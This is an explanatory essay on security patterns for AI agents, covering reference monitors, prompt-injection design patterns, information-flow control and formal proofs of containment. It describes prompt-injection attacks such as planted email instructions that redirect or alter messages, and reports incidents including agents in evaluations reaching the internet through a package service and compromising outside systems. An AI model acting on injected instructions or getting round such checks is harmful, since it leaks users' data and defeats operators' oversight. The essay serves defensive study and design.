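# Architectural conformance and actual safety in AI agent security patterns

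## What a security pattern settles and what it leaves to the host

A security pattern for AI agents is a reusable software design that determines where a program checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. Developers need such designs because language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or an email. The pattern leaves the policy, the rules that determine which actions the check allows, to the host. The host is the application that connects the model to its tools, or the operator running that application.

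Conformance means that a system has the parts its pattern prescribes, in the prescribed relations. Safety means that the deployed agent does not cause the harms its operator and users meant to exclude. A conforming agent can therefore still send a confidential file to the wrong person if a rule allows it.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. An agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The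 model then writes another call or a final answer. Since every action goes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum considers it a natural place for logging, verification and enforcement.

The same loop makes prompt injection possible. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts carry authority. Anyone who can get text to the agent can include instructions, and the agent may follow them. In the brief's example, an unknown sender emails instructions for a user's mail agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

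Model developers train models to resist prompt injection, and the training helps. But in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) class such training as a heuristic without guarantees. They ask what a designer can still guarantee if the model remains vulnerable.

### The reference monitor

Computer security answered a very similar question fifty years earlier. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a specialist panel's analysis of the problem. The panel was worried about a malicious user who could write programs and already had a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders out would not address the threat.

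The panel's proposal was to compare every reference a program makes, whether to data, to a device or to another program, with a list of what that program's user may do. They pictured the list as a matrix. Subjects (users and programs) label the rows, objects (files, devices, other programs) label the columns, and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as READ or WRITE. Anderson called the idea a reference monitor, and set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

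- It must be tamperproof, because anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows that it works in every case.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, did not meet the requirements. It confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended that confinement whenever its supervisor program did work on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

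All three requirements concern the machinery, not the entries in the matrix. A matrix that gave every clerk WRITE access to the payroll would still satisfy them. Anderson wanted programs held to the references that "an external authority" had approved, but did not specify what that authority should approve. This was reasonable for the Air Force, because the military already had classification rules and people to apply them. The operator of a mail agent usually has no comparable rules or staff.

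### Mechanism and policy

Hydra, an operating system that Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s, made this division of labour a design principle. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *HYDRA* (1974) that "Protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". Hydra's kernel, the privileged core of the system, provided facilities for building a highly secure system but did not supply the security itself.

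*Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson) gives the example of a file whose creator later wants to withdraw another user's access. Hydra had one mechanism that permits revocation and another, "freezing", that prevents it, and whoever built the file system chose between them. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) applies the same separation of policy from mechanism to scheduling, paging and protection. The kernel it describes consists almost entirely of mechanisms, and its few policy decisions serve only to share out the hardware fairly.

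Hydra did not fully separate policy from mechanism, and Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, calls the result a compromise. Consulting an outside policy program at every scheduling decision would have been too slow, and the designers had to assume that such a program might contain bugs or be malicious. They therefore put what Wulf describes as a parametrised policy into the kernel, a fixed scheduling scheme whose priorities and time slices an outside program could set.

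Each agent security pattern sets some policy by permanently ruling out certain behaviour. It also has parameters that the host fills in, and in a mail agent those parameters can determine who receives the mail.

### Six patterns and their open parameters

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues derive their six patterns from the single principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They distinguish these patterns from general good practices, such as sandboxing actions or asking the user to confirm sensitive ones, which they recommend for every agent.

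| Pattern | What it fixes | What the host must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never receives their results | Which actions are on the list, and what may fill any blanks in them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Which tools a plan may contain, and which arguments each call may carry |
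| Map-reduce | A separate model instance reads each document and returns a constrained answer | The permitted form of the answer, and what later steps may do with it |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text; the model that reads it has no tools | Which sources count as untrusted, and which tools may receive the reading model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then runs on the untrusted data | Which calls the program may make, and with what data |
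| Context-minimisation | The system drops the user's prompt once it has served to form a request | What to drop, when, and what the remaining request may contain |

The risks in the right-hand column matter in practice. A file assistant built on plan-then-execute might commit to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A planted instruction cannot add a third command, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still lead the assistant to look for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. In the dual LLM pattern, the reading model can call no tools, but if its job is to draft a reply, an attacker can shape the draft that goes to the user's colleagues. Map-reduce does better in the same paper's invoice example, where one model instance per file answers only whether the file contains an invoice. At worst, a malicious file would be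 mistaken for an invoice, and its author could have achieved the same result by sending a real one.

An attacker's influence depends on how narrow a channel the host leaves open. An attacker can convey very little through a yes-or-no answer, but as much as they like through a free-text email body.

CaMeL, a code-then-execute system, shows the same division. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's command into code in a restricted Python-like language, and a custom interpreter runs the code while tracking where each piece of data came from and enforcing security policies. The Forum calls the resulting guarantees deterministic, unlike those of a classifier that detects attacks with some probability. The interpreter applies the policy deterministically, but someone still has to write the policy.

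### Three questions

An enforcement point is the place where an agent's software allows a proposed action, refuses it or sends it to a person. For any agent that has one, it helps to check three things separately, because the agent can pass on any two and fail on the third: whether every relevant action goes through the enforcement point, whether the rules are right, and whether the policy inputs are true. Policy inputs are the facts a rule relies on, such as who a recipient is or where a piece of text came from.

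*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, collects incidents that illustrate each kind of failure. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, agents with no direct route to the internet reached it through a shared package service, which made outbound requests on their behalf. The agents then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restriction on direct connections was in force but did not cover the indirect path, so some relevant actions were never checked.

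Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a different weakness. It asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. This check worked, but the list of commands exempt from it wrongly included a network diagnostic tool whose name lookups could carry data out of the machine.

ChatGPT's memory feature stores what looks like the user's own preferences, but a flaw in the macOS app let text from an untrusted website or document enter that store. Any rule that trusts the store because its contents come from the user therefore relies on a false assumption. Better proof of origin would only partly help because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes, authentication establishes where something came from but not whether it is safe or correct.

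Real failures do not fit this sorting neatly. The position paper classifies its eleven documented attacks by the security principles they violated. Each attack violated at least two, and all eleven involved information flowing somewhere it should not have gone.

### One mail agent, three policies

Suppose a user asks a mail agent to summarise the emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent follows plan-then-execute. Before it opens any email, it commits to a plan: search for the project emails, summarise them, look up the manager's address, send one message. The plan leaves the recipient's address blank until it runs, and an enforcement point outside the model checks every send. The host can give that enforcement point one of three policies:

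- Policy A allows every send.
- Policy B allows a send to any address inside the company.
- Policy C allows a send only to recipients the user named in the request.

All three cases use the same pattern and the same code to apply it. An architectural review for a fixed plan and a check before each send would pass all of them.

If one of the project emails contains a planted instruction and the model follows it, the plan stops the attacker from adding a second message, but the instruction can influence what goes into the plan's blanks.

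| What the agent proposes | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to the manager | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Send it to an outside address | Sends | Refuses | Refuses |
| Send it to an unrelated colleague | Sends | Sends | Refuses |
| Send the manager a summary that the attacker has altered | Sends | Sends | Sends |

Under policy A, the enforcement point runs every time but blocks nothing. Policy B stops the leak to the outside address, and a sensible administrator might write such a rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against this reasoning in their study of an email assistant. They write that treating internal mail as relatively safe does prevent data from leaving the organisation, but an attacker may instead want, for example, to send a message in the user's name asking a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. And if the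 project concerns redundancies, for instance, the summary should not go to the unrelated colleague either.

Policy C blocks both redirected sends but does nothing about the last row, because a rule about recipients doesn't restrict content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a request to send the day's schedule to "my boss John Doe". The plan can fix the address, but an instruction planted in the calendar can still change the body of the message arbitrarily. To protect the content, the host needs a way to track which text came from whom, which is the purpose of information-flow control.

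Policy C also blocks some legitimate requests. In another example from the same study, the user asks the agent to notify their regular collaborators of a coming holiday. Because the user has named nobody and the agent has to work out the list from past mail, the strict form of policy C blocks every message. Policy C also allows some messages that policy B blocks, such as one the user asks the agent to send to a client outside the company. A more serious problem arises if the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email. The user has then chosen the attacker as the recipient, so C allows the reply even if the attacker's email induces the agent to include more information than the user intended.

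The user named a role, "manager", but policy C requires an address. If the harness takes the address from the company directory, it is probably correct. If the model infers it from the signature in a project email, whoever wrote that email can influence which address the policy treats as the manager's, so the same policy text does not keep the summary from an attacker.

In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, ElBendary (2026) similarly distinguishes structural integrity, which a program can verify deterministically, from semantic safety, which it cannot. The proposed architecture binds each operation to a contract, a machine-checkable statement of what must hold before and after the operation, and verifies the structural parts with ordinary code rather than a language model. However, ElBendary cautions that incomplete, outdated or wrongly modelled rules can spread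 errors through the whole system. Policy B is a wrongly modelled rule because it treats everyone inside the company as entitled to read a message, and the enforcement point applies that mistake to every message.

### Is enforcement enough?

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) argues strongly for enforcement over the usual alternative of writing safety instructions into the agent's prompt. Fokou objects that the model processes those instructions with the same mechanism as the attacker's text, so an injection that compromises the model also defeats the instructions. Long conversations weaken the instructions further, and in multi-agent systems one compromised model compromises the next. Fokou compares prompt instructions to a security policy that users are asked to follow but the operating system does not enforce.

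The proposed remedy splits the agent into two processes. One runs the model and cannot execute anything, and the other executes actions. A validator sits between them, and the model's process can neither read nor modify it. The validator applies fixed rules first, then classifiers, and uses a language model only for cases that need more judgement.

Fokou assumes that the model has been completely taken over, so the test bypasses it and sends harmful tool calls straight to the boundary. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 such calls in nine categories, missing about three, with no false alarms. The strictest configuration blocked them all. This is good evidence that protection can survive the total loss of the model, which no prompt can offer. It is weaker evidence that the rules are right, because somebody had to decide in advance that each of the 280 calls was an attack. A summary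 sent to the wrong colleague looks much like one sent to the right colleague, so a validator can block it only if it has information about the intended recipient.

Like Fokou, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted and calls for a reference monitor outside it, but it questions where the policy will come from. A phone developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and requests permissions to match, whereas an agent's user states a task in ordinary language, often incompletely, and the task changes as the work goes on. Formal policy languages cannot express constraints such as "do not share sensitive data", because the meaning of "sensitive" shifts with context.

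According to the paper, a translation is correct if the natural-language policy and its formal version authorise exactly the same actions, out of all those the agent might propose, in every state the deployment can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the natural-language policy is ambiguous. Someone first has to say what its terms refer to, which for the mail agent means "project emails", "manager" and perhaps "colleague". A language model could translate the policy, but with no guarantee of correctness, and using one to judge each action as it is proposed would make the monitor unpredictable. The paper treats correct translation as an open research problem.

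That doubt is not a reason to go back to relying on the model. The position paper argues that explicit policies have advantages even when imperfect, because people can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, analyse the rules before anything goes wrong, and narrow the set of permitted actions without losing any earlier exclusion. The last advantage applies only when a change actually narrows the set. Moving the mail agent from policy A to policy B does this, but moving it from B to C readmits outside recipients whom the user has named. To keep every exclusion, a host would have to require both rules at once, and the agent could then no longer write to clients.

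The two positions conflict more in practice when the host asks more of the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific applications. If an agent only sends a project summary to one manager, at an address from the company directory, its operator can write the correct rule for recipients in one line, although the content of the summary remains exposed. If a user tells the same agent to "deal with my inbox", the operator must write rules for messages they cannot foresee.

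## What information-flow proofs guarantee

A rule about recipients could not protect the content of the mail agent's summary, because it does not check whose words the message contains. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling each piece of data with who may read it (confidentiality) or how far to trust its source (integrity). The software carries the labels along as the agent copies and combines the data, and checks them before any of the data reaches a tool.

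Information-flow control lets researchers prove mathematically that data with a given label never reaches certain places, whatever the model does. Every such proof starts from labels, rules and exceptions that somebody chose for the deployment.

### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. In May 2026, Microsoft announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). Microsoft classes the feature as experimental.

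In its simplest form, a FIDES label marks data as public (L) or secret (H), and as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The expression x ⊑ y means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y. L ⊑ H because public data may go into a secret file, and T ⊑ U because trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything made from public and secret data is therefore secret, and anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A set of labels with this kind of order and join is called a lattice.

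A host can replace "public" and "secret" with the set of people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the sets. If A, B and C may read one email, and B, C and D may read another, the label of a summary of both is

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A may read the first email but not the summary, because the summary could reveal something from the second email. Integrity labels can also list people, namely everyone who could have written the data. The join of two integrity labels is the union of their lists, since anyone on either list may have contributed to the result.

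Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced the response. FIDES therefore gives each response the join of the labels on every message and tool description in the prompt. One untrusted email in the conversation makes the next response untrusted, along with any tool call in that response.

On its own, this would stop most useful work soon after the agent opened its first email. To avoid that, when a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can summarise the contents into a second variable, as in the dual LLM pattern. The planning model can then send the second variable to the manager without reading the emails.

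### Where the loop applies the policy

FIDES runs a loop that alternates between querying the model and carrying out the tool calls it proposes. Its treatment of a tool call comes down to a few lines:

```
for a proposed call f(a1, ..., an):
    if not policy(call): abort
    run f(a1, ..., an)
    label the result with the join of the labels on
        the call, its arguments and everything f reads
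```

The policy is a parameter of this algorithm, like the planner, the model and the set of tools, so a host could supply the equivalent of the mail agent's policy A, which returns "true" for every call. The loop would still propagate the labels and evaluate the policy for each call, but it would block nothing. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with its policy checks turned off, some injected instructions succeeded.

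They give two example policies. The policy on consequential actions permits a call only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_n = (T, _),

where ℓ_f is the label on the decision to call f, ℓ_1 to ℓ_n are the labels on its arguments, and the underscore stands for any confidentiality label. Everything that went into the call must be trusted.

The policy on confidentiality applies to a call that sends an argument a through a channel, such as an email or a group chat. If R is the set of people who can read the channel, the policy permits the call only if

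ℓ_a = (_, S) and R ⊆ S.

Everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it. (Costa and colleagues write the second condition as S ⊑ R, because in this lattice a smaller set of readers is a more restrictive label.)

Suppose B is the mail agent's user, C is the manager, and the agent is summarising the two emails above. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send the summary to C but not to A, a colleague at the same company. A rule that treated all internal addresses alike would have allowed both. But if C had not been a reader of the second email, the policy would also have blocked the summary to C, which the user had asked for.

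As written, the policy on consequential actions blocks the summary even when it is going to C, because its text comes from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy for sending messages, in which the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the body may be untrusted. The task then works, but an attacker can again influence the summary. In their example, an email causes the summarising model to return an empty summary. They note that a host who cares about this can require trusted arguments, which blocks the summary again. The host can express either policy with information-flow control, but must still choose between them.

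The confidentiality policy limits what an injected instruction can disclose, but it does not stop prompt injection. With only the policy on consequential actions, an agent may send data to people outside the data's reader set, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the call. This amounts to a form of declassification, a deliberate exception that lowers the secrecy of data. The corresponding exception for integrity is endorsement, which raises the trust placed in data.

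### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

Costa and colleagues prove that their loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. To define it, they divide the agent's stored data into public and secret parts. Two stores d₁ and d₂ are equivalent to an outside observer, written d₁ =_L d₂, if their public parts agree. Now take the tool calls from one run of the agent, and let g be their combined effect on the store. Explicit secrecy requires that

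whenever d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Running the same actions on different secrets must produce the same public results. This rules out any action that copies a secret into a public place.

Explicit secrecy does not rule out leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent checks a private calendar and fetches a public web page only if the user is away. The request contains nothing from the calendar, but the page's owner can infer from it that the user is away. This is an implicit flow, where information is revealed by the choice of action instead of the data in it. Explicit secrecy permits such flows because it only compares replays of the same sequence of actions.

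The confidentiality version of noninterference requires that two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets look the same to an observer who sees only public data. The integrity version requires that two runs whose inputs differ only in untrusted data produce the same trusted results. The agent that consults the calendar fails the confidentiality version because the visit happens in one run but not the other. Neither version covers anything the formal model omits, and Costa and colleagues' model omits timing and the size of network packets.

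Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they considered noninterference too restrictive. They argue that enforcing it would essentially require an agent to stop making publicly visible tool calls once it had called any tool that might read a secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user wants it to answer anyone's meeting request with the user's availability. The reply depends on a private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference by replying as the user wants. Noninterference does not allow intended disclosures, so a host who starts from it must add them as exceptions.

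### The branch not taken

Even a system designed to track implicit flows can miss some. Such a system usually keeps a program-counter label, which records the secrecy or trust level of the conditions that led to the current instruction. If a program sets a variable because a secret condition was true, the system marks the variable as secret too.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a gap in how CaMeL does this. Fenton described the problem in 1974. It arises with two variables, temp and copy, both initially true and public, and two instructions that depend on a secret true-or-false value.

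| Instruction | If the secret is true | If the secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| If the secret is true, set temp to false | temp becomes false and secret | Skipped; temp stays true and public |
| If temp is true, set copy to false | Skipped; copy stays true and public | copy becomes false and public |

In both runs, copy ends up equal to the secret but has a public label, so a later check allows its release. The tracker raises a variable's label when the program assigns to that variable under a secret condition. When the secret is true, the second assignment, which should have raised the label on copy, never runs.

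A system can avoid the leak by examining both branches in advance. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the model writes its whole plan in a small, restricted language. Before any tool runs, a checker applies each condition's label to every step in both of its branches.

Alternatively, the system can halt whenever a program tries to change public state under a secret condition. In the example, this stops the run at the first instruction if the secret is true. An observer may notice that the run stopped, which reveals one bit. One such leak would be tolerable, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracker sits inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts and does not track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time, even though the tracker enforces its rules.

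### A theorem for a whole language

Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built out of functions. Prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running model-written code are all operations in the language, and each propagates labels. A developer who wants a retry loop has to write it in LLMbda too, so labels also propagate through the loop.

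Their main theorem is a version of noninterference that allows for randomness and for runs that never finish. Take an observer who can see data up to some label m, and two starting points that differ only in data this observer cannot see. Since a language model responds at random, each starting point leads to a distribution over what the observer sees at the end. Call these μ₀ and μ₁. Their probabilities may add up to less than one, because some runs produce no result. According to the theorem, a single distribution ω exists, with a total of at most one, such that

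μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every outcome.

If both programs always finish, this forces μ₀ and μ₁ to be equal, and the observer learns nothing. Otherwise the difference has a limit. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that each program produces no result, then

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2,

where q ranges over what the observer can see. With failure rates of 10% and 20%, for example, the distance is at most 0.15. A refused check also leaves a run without a result, so the limit is loose for an agent that its policy often halts.

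The proof constructs ω by running a version of the program that skips each computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer cannot see. This version ignores the hidden data, so it gives the same ω for both starting points. Skipping a computation can only make the program more likely to finish, so ω is at least as large as μ₀ and μ₁ everywhere.

Garby and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically verifies each step. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code, regardless of how the model behaves. The interpreter that calls the model is part of the same Lean development, which narrows the common gap between a proof about an idealised design and the software people run. However, the formal model still treats all data sources as part of the program.

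### Exceptions a reviewer can find

A useful agent needs exceptions to these rules. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sorts incoming emails into a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category comes from an untrusted email, so a tool that requires a trusted subject will reject it.

FIDES can handle this by adding a data type, such as yes-or-no, list or free text, to the label. The host's policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer because an attacker can convey only one bit through it. Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody looking at a run can tell whether an admitted value is one the designers intended to allow or a leak of the same form.

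In LLMbda, a program has to apply an operation called endorse to raise the trust placed in a value. If the program asks for label l₁ on a value that has label l₂, the result has the label

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of l₁, confidentiality of l₂⟩,

where pc is the program-counter label. The value becomes as trusted as the program asked, but keeps its secrecy. Including pc means that code running because of untrusted data cannot make anything trusted, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the model to write an endorsement in an untrusted context. A reviewer can search a program for the word "endorse" and find every place where it raises trust.

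A second theorem, also checked in Lean, covers programs with endorsements. For an observer concerned only with secrecy, noninterference still holds whatever the program endorses and whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses. But the host decides which part of a label counts as integrity and which as confidentiality. Garby and colleagues point out that if the whole label counts as integrity, endorse can change anything and the security condition becomes vacuous. The theorem is then still true but guarantees nothing, just as the FIDES loop remains intact under a policy that allows everything.

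Making exceptions visible does not ensure that anyone reviews them. In the banking agent that Garby and colleagues built, the planning model writes endorsements into the code it generates for each task. It does this before seeing untrusted data, so an attacker cannot dictate them, but a person who wanted to approve them would have to read a new program every time. In one task, the agent had to make a payment by following instructions in a file. The model endorsed details from the file, and in two test runs an attacker who had replaced the file's contents received the money. Without the endorsement, the check blocked both the attack and the legitimate task.

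Garby and colleagues also offer a restricted form of endorse that accepts only values from a fixed list. It works for categories but would reject the account numbers and amounts that the banking agent needs.

### What the theorems take as given

Each theorem shows that, given a set of source labels, tool checks and permitted exceptions, information flows only as they allow, except through channels that the formal model leaves out. The labels, checks or exceptions can be wrong while the theorem stays true.

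Initial labels can be wrong. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. They acknowledge that somebody may have shared the email more widely, in which case the label is too strict and the agent may refuse a legitimate request. A label that is too permissive is more dangerous. If someone in personnel mistakenly copies D into an email about redundancies, D becomes an authorised reader. The check that every recipient is an authorised reader (R ⊆ S) then passes, and the agent may send D a summary of the email, with every label propagated correctly from the mistaken one.

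Trust labels are no easier to assign correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in their benchmark targeted it. This gave their experiment a clear baseline, but a host has no list of future attacks. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates were labeled trusted, so the agent could treat a large amount as suspicious and change the password without violating the policy. If outsiders can make payments into such an account, they can influence that decision through data labeled trusted.

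Designers also disagree about which data to trust. Costa and colleagues assume tool descriptions are trustworthy, while Girrens and Wang assume an attacker may have written them.

LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, the least restrictive label, so developers need to label only data that is secret or untrusted. But if a developer connects a new mailbox and forgets to label it, strangers' emails count as trusted and the user's private correspondence counts as public. Both then pass checks that would have stopped them if they had been labelled correctly. The noninterference theorem still holds, because it covers only data labelled secret or untrusted.

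Girrens and Wang chose the opposite default for stored data. If a plan retrieves an item that has no label, their checker rejects the plan, so the mistake causes a failed task instead of a leak. This protects against missing labels but not incorrect ones, and the design depends on whoever deploys it to set the labels and tool policies correctly. Software can also lose a label while it runs, which, under a permissive default, has the same effect as never setting one.

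Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it. Any attack the classifier misses is then treated as trusted data, and a deterministic check downstream allows it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

Allowing exceptions for small amounts of information limits how much an attacker can communicate, but not necessarily how much harm they can do. In another of their examples, the reading model chooses between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. A choice between three options conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, but a single bit is enough to determine whether a payment is approved.

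### The same limit in other verified designs

Designs built on other kinds of proof have the same limit. In the design described in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), several agents propose changes to a shared state, and a central component commits a change only if it preserves a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Suppose a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent proposes spending $45,000 while another proposes $60,000. Each expense would be acceptable alone, but the central component receives both proposals and can refuse the second.

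Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, including proposals that result from prompt injection. The threat model explicitly excludes badly specified invariants, which the system will enforce even if this makes it misbehave. For example, if the budget should have been $10,000 but the invariant sets a different figure, the system will enforce the wrong budget. A human expert writes an ontology, a formal description of the field, and Sterling uses a language model to derive the invariants from it. The proof does not cover errors in that derivation.

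In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat the model as a procedure that can return any action in a fixed set of types, and prove that the framework around it enforces its policy whichever action the model returns. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using the verification language Dafny. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a designated folder, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps.

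They identify three ways a deployed system could still fail. The proof might fail, which Dafny would report. An external effect might bypass the interface that the proof covers. Or the policy might not express what its authors wanted.

Something close to the last of these happened in Moon and Varshney's own experiment, in which they used language models to write the formal specifications from a template. For one agent, the template had no field for an important effect, and a model that could see the agent's code left the nearest field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty record is automatically true, so the rule monitored nothing. Dafny still accepted the specification, which also passed three further checks designed to catch poor specifications. Moon and Varshney propose an additional test for this problem. They also warn that a framework whose actions include a general command shell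 gets little from the proof, because that one action can do almost anything.

To avoid listing the permitted disclosures for each task, Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the user's private data, some input to the reference agent would also have let the attacker distinguish them. An assistant that shares its user's availability passes because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. It fails if an injected instruction also gets it to disclose a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

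Unlike the FIDES loop, this criterion can catch a monitor that allows everything. Such a monitor fails as soon as an injection makes the agent disclose something that no input could have made the reference agent disclose. But a monitor that refuses everything passes, because the reference agent has the same monitor and is equally useless. Dongol therefore recommends checking separately that the agent completes its tasks.

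The criterion can also allow more disclosure than a user might expect. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right. For any two secrets, some guess would distinguish them, so an injection that discloses the entire secret still counts as relatively secure. Dongol defines a stricter version for such cases.

Dongol checked the definitions and theorems in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. They apply only if a deployment meets seven assumptions, such as that the model can reach tools only through the monitor and that attackers cannot write to trusted inputs. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders breaks the assumption about trusted inputs. The theorems do not cover whether the plan is correct. If a plan sends the calendar to the wrong people, the reference agent makes the same mistake, so comparing the deployed agent with it will not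 reveal the fault.

### What a proof saves the reviewer

Although every proof depends on a policy that may be wrong, Moon and Varshney argue that a proof is useful because it shortens the list of things people must trust. Their list still includes the policy, the mapping between the formal model and the software, the assumption that no effect bypasses the interface, a small amount of connecting code, and Dafny. It does not include the AI model, its prompts or its training, so an operator can switch to a more capable model without redoing the proof.

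Garby and colleagues make a similar case for LLMbda. If a plan contains no endorsements, even a completely compromised model cannot use the plan to do more than the tool library allows. The library's developer has to label the sources correctly and keep the checks at the tools.

With a proof, the mail agent's reviewer no longer has to consider how the model might respond to any email anyone could send. The reviewer has the much smaller task of examining the labels for the mailbox and the company directory, the rule for sending messages, any exceptions, and whether all actions go through the check. How much work remains depends on the host. A narrow set of tools with two or three fixed exceptions may fit on a page, but an agent that can run any shell command, or that writes new endorsements for every task, gives the reviewer far more to read. The reviewer also needs to know what the operator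 wants, because no proof assistant can determine whether D was supposed to see the redundancy email.

A proof also helps after a failure. If an agent's enforcement has a valid proof but a confidential summary still reaches someone who shouldn't have it, an investigator can look for a wrong label, a bad rule, a careless exception or a path around the check. People can correct each of these without retraining the model.

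## What capability systems guarantee

A capability restricts which files, mailboxes or servers an agent can reach, whereas labels restrict where data may go once the agent has it. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it, so a program without the token for a file has no way to request it. Researchers can prove strong limits on how these tokens spread between programs, but the host still determines which tokens each program starts with.

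### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in SYSX that recorded which language features people used. To let it write that file, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

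The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system had checked the request and applied its rule correctly. The compiler's code had also been correct until it "became wrong" when Tymshare added the licence. Somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice this.

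The obvious repairs did not work. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse to write to anything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would have needed an update for each new one. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and authority over things other than files needed separate mechanisms. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

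Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a given file. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a token for the statistics file only, and the user would pass it a token for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not pass the compiler a token for it.

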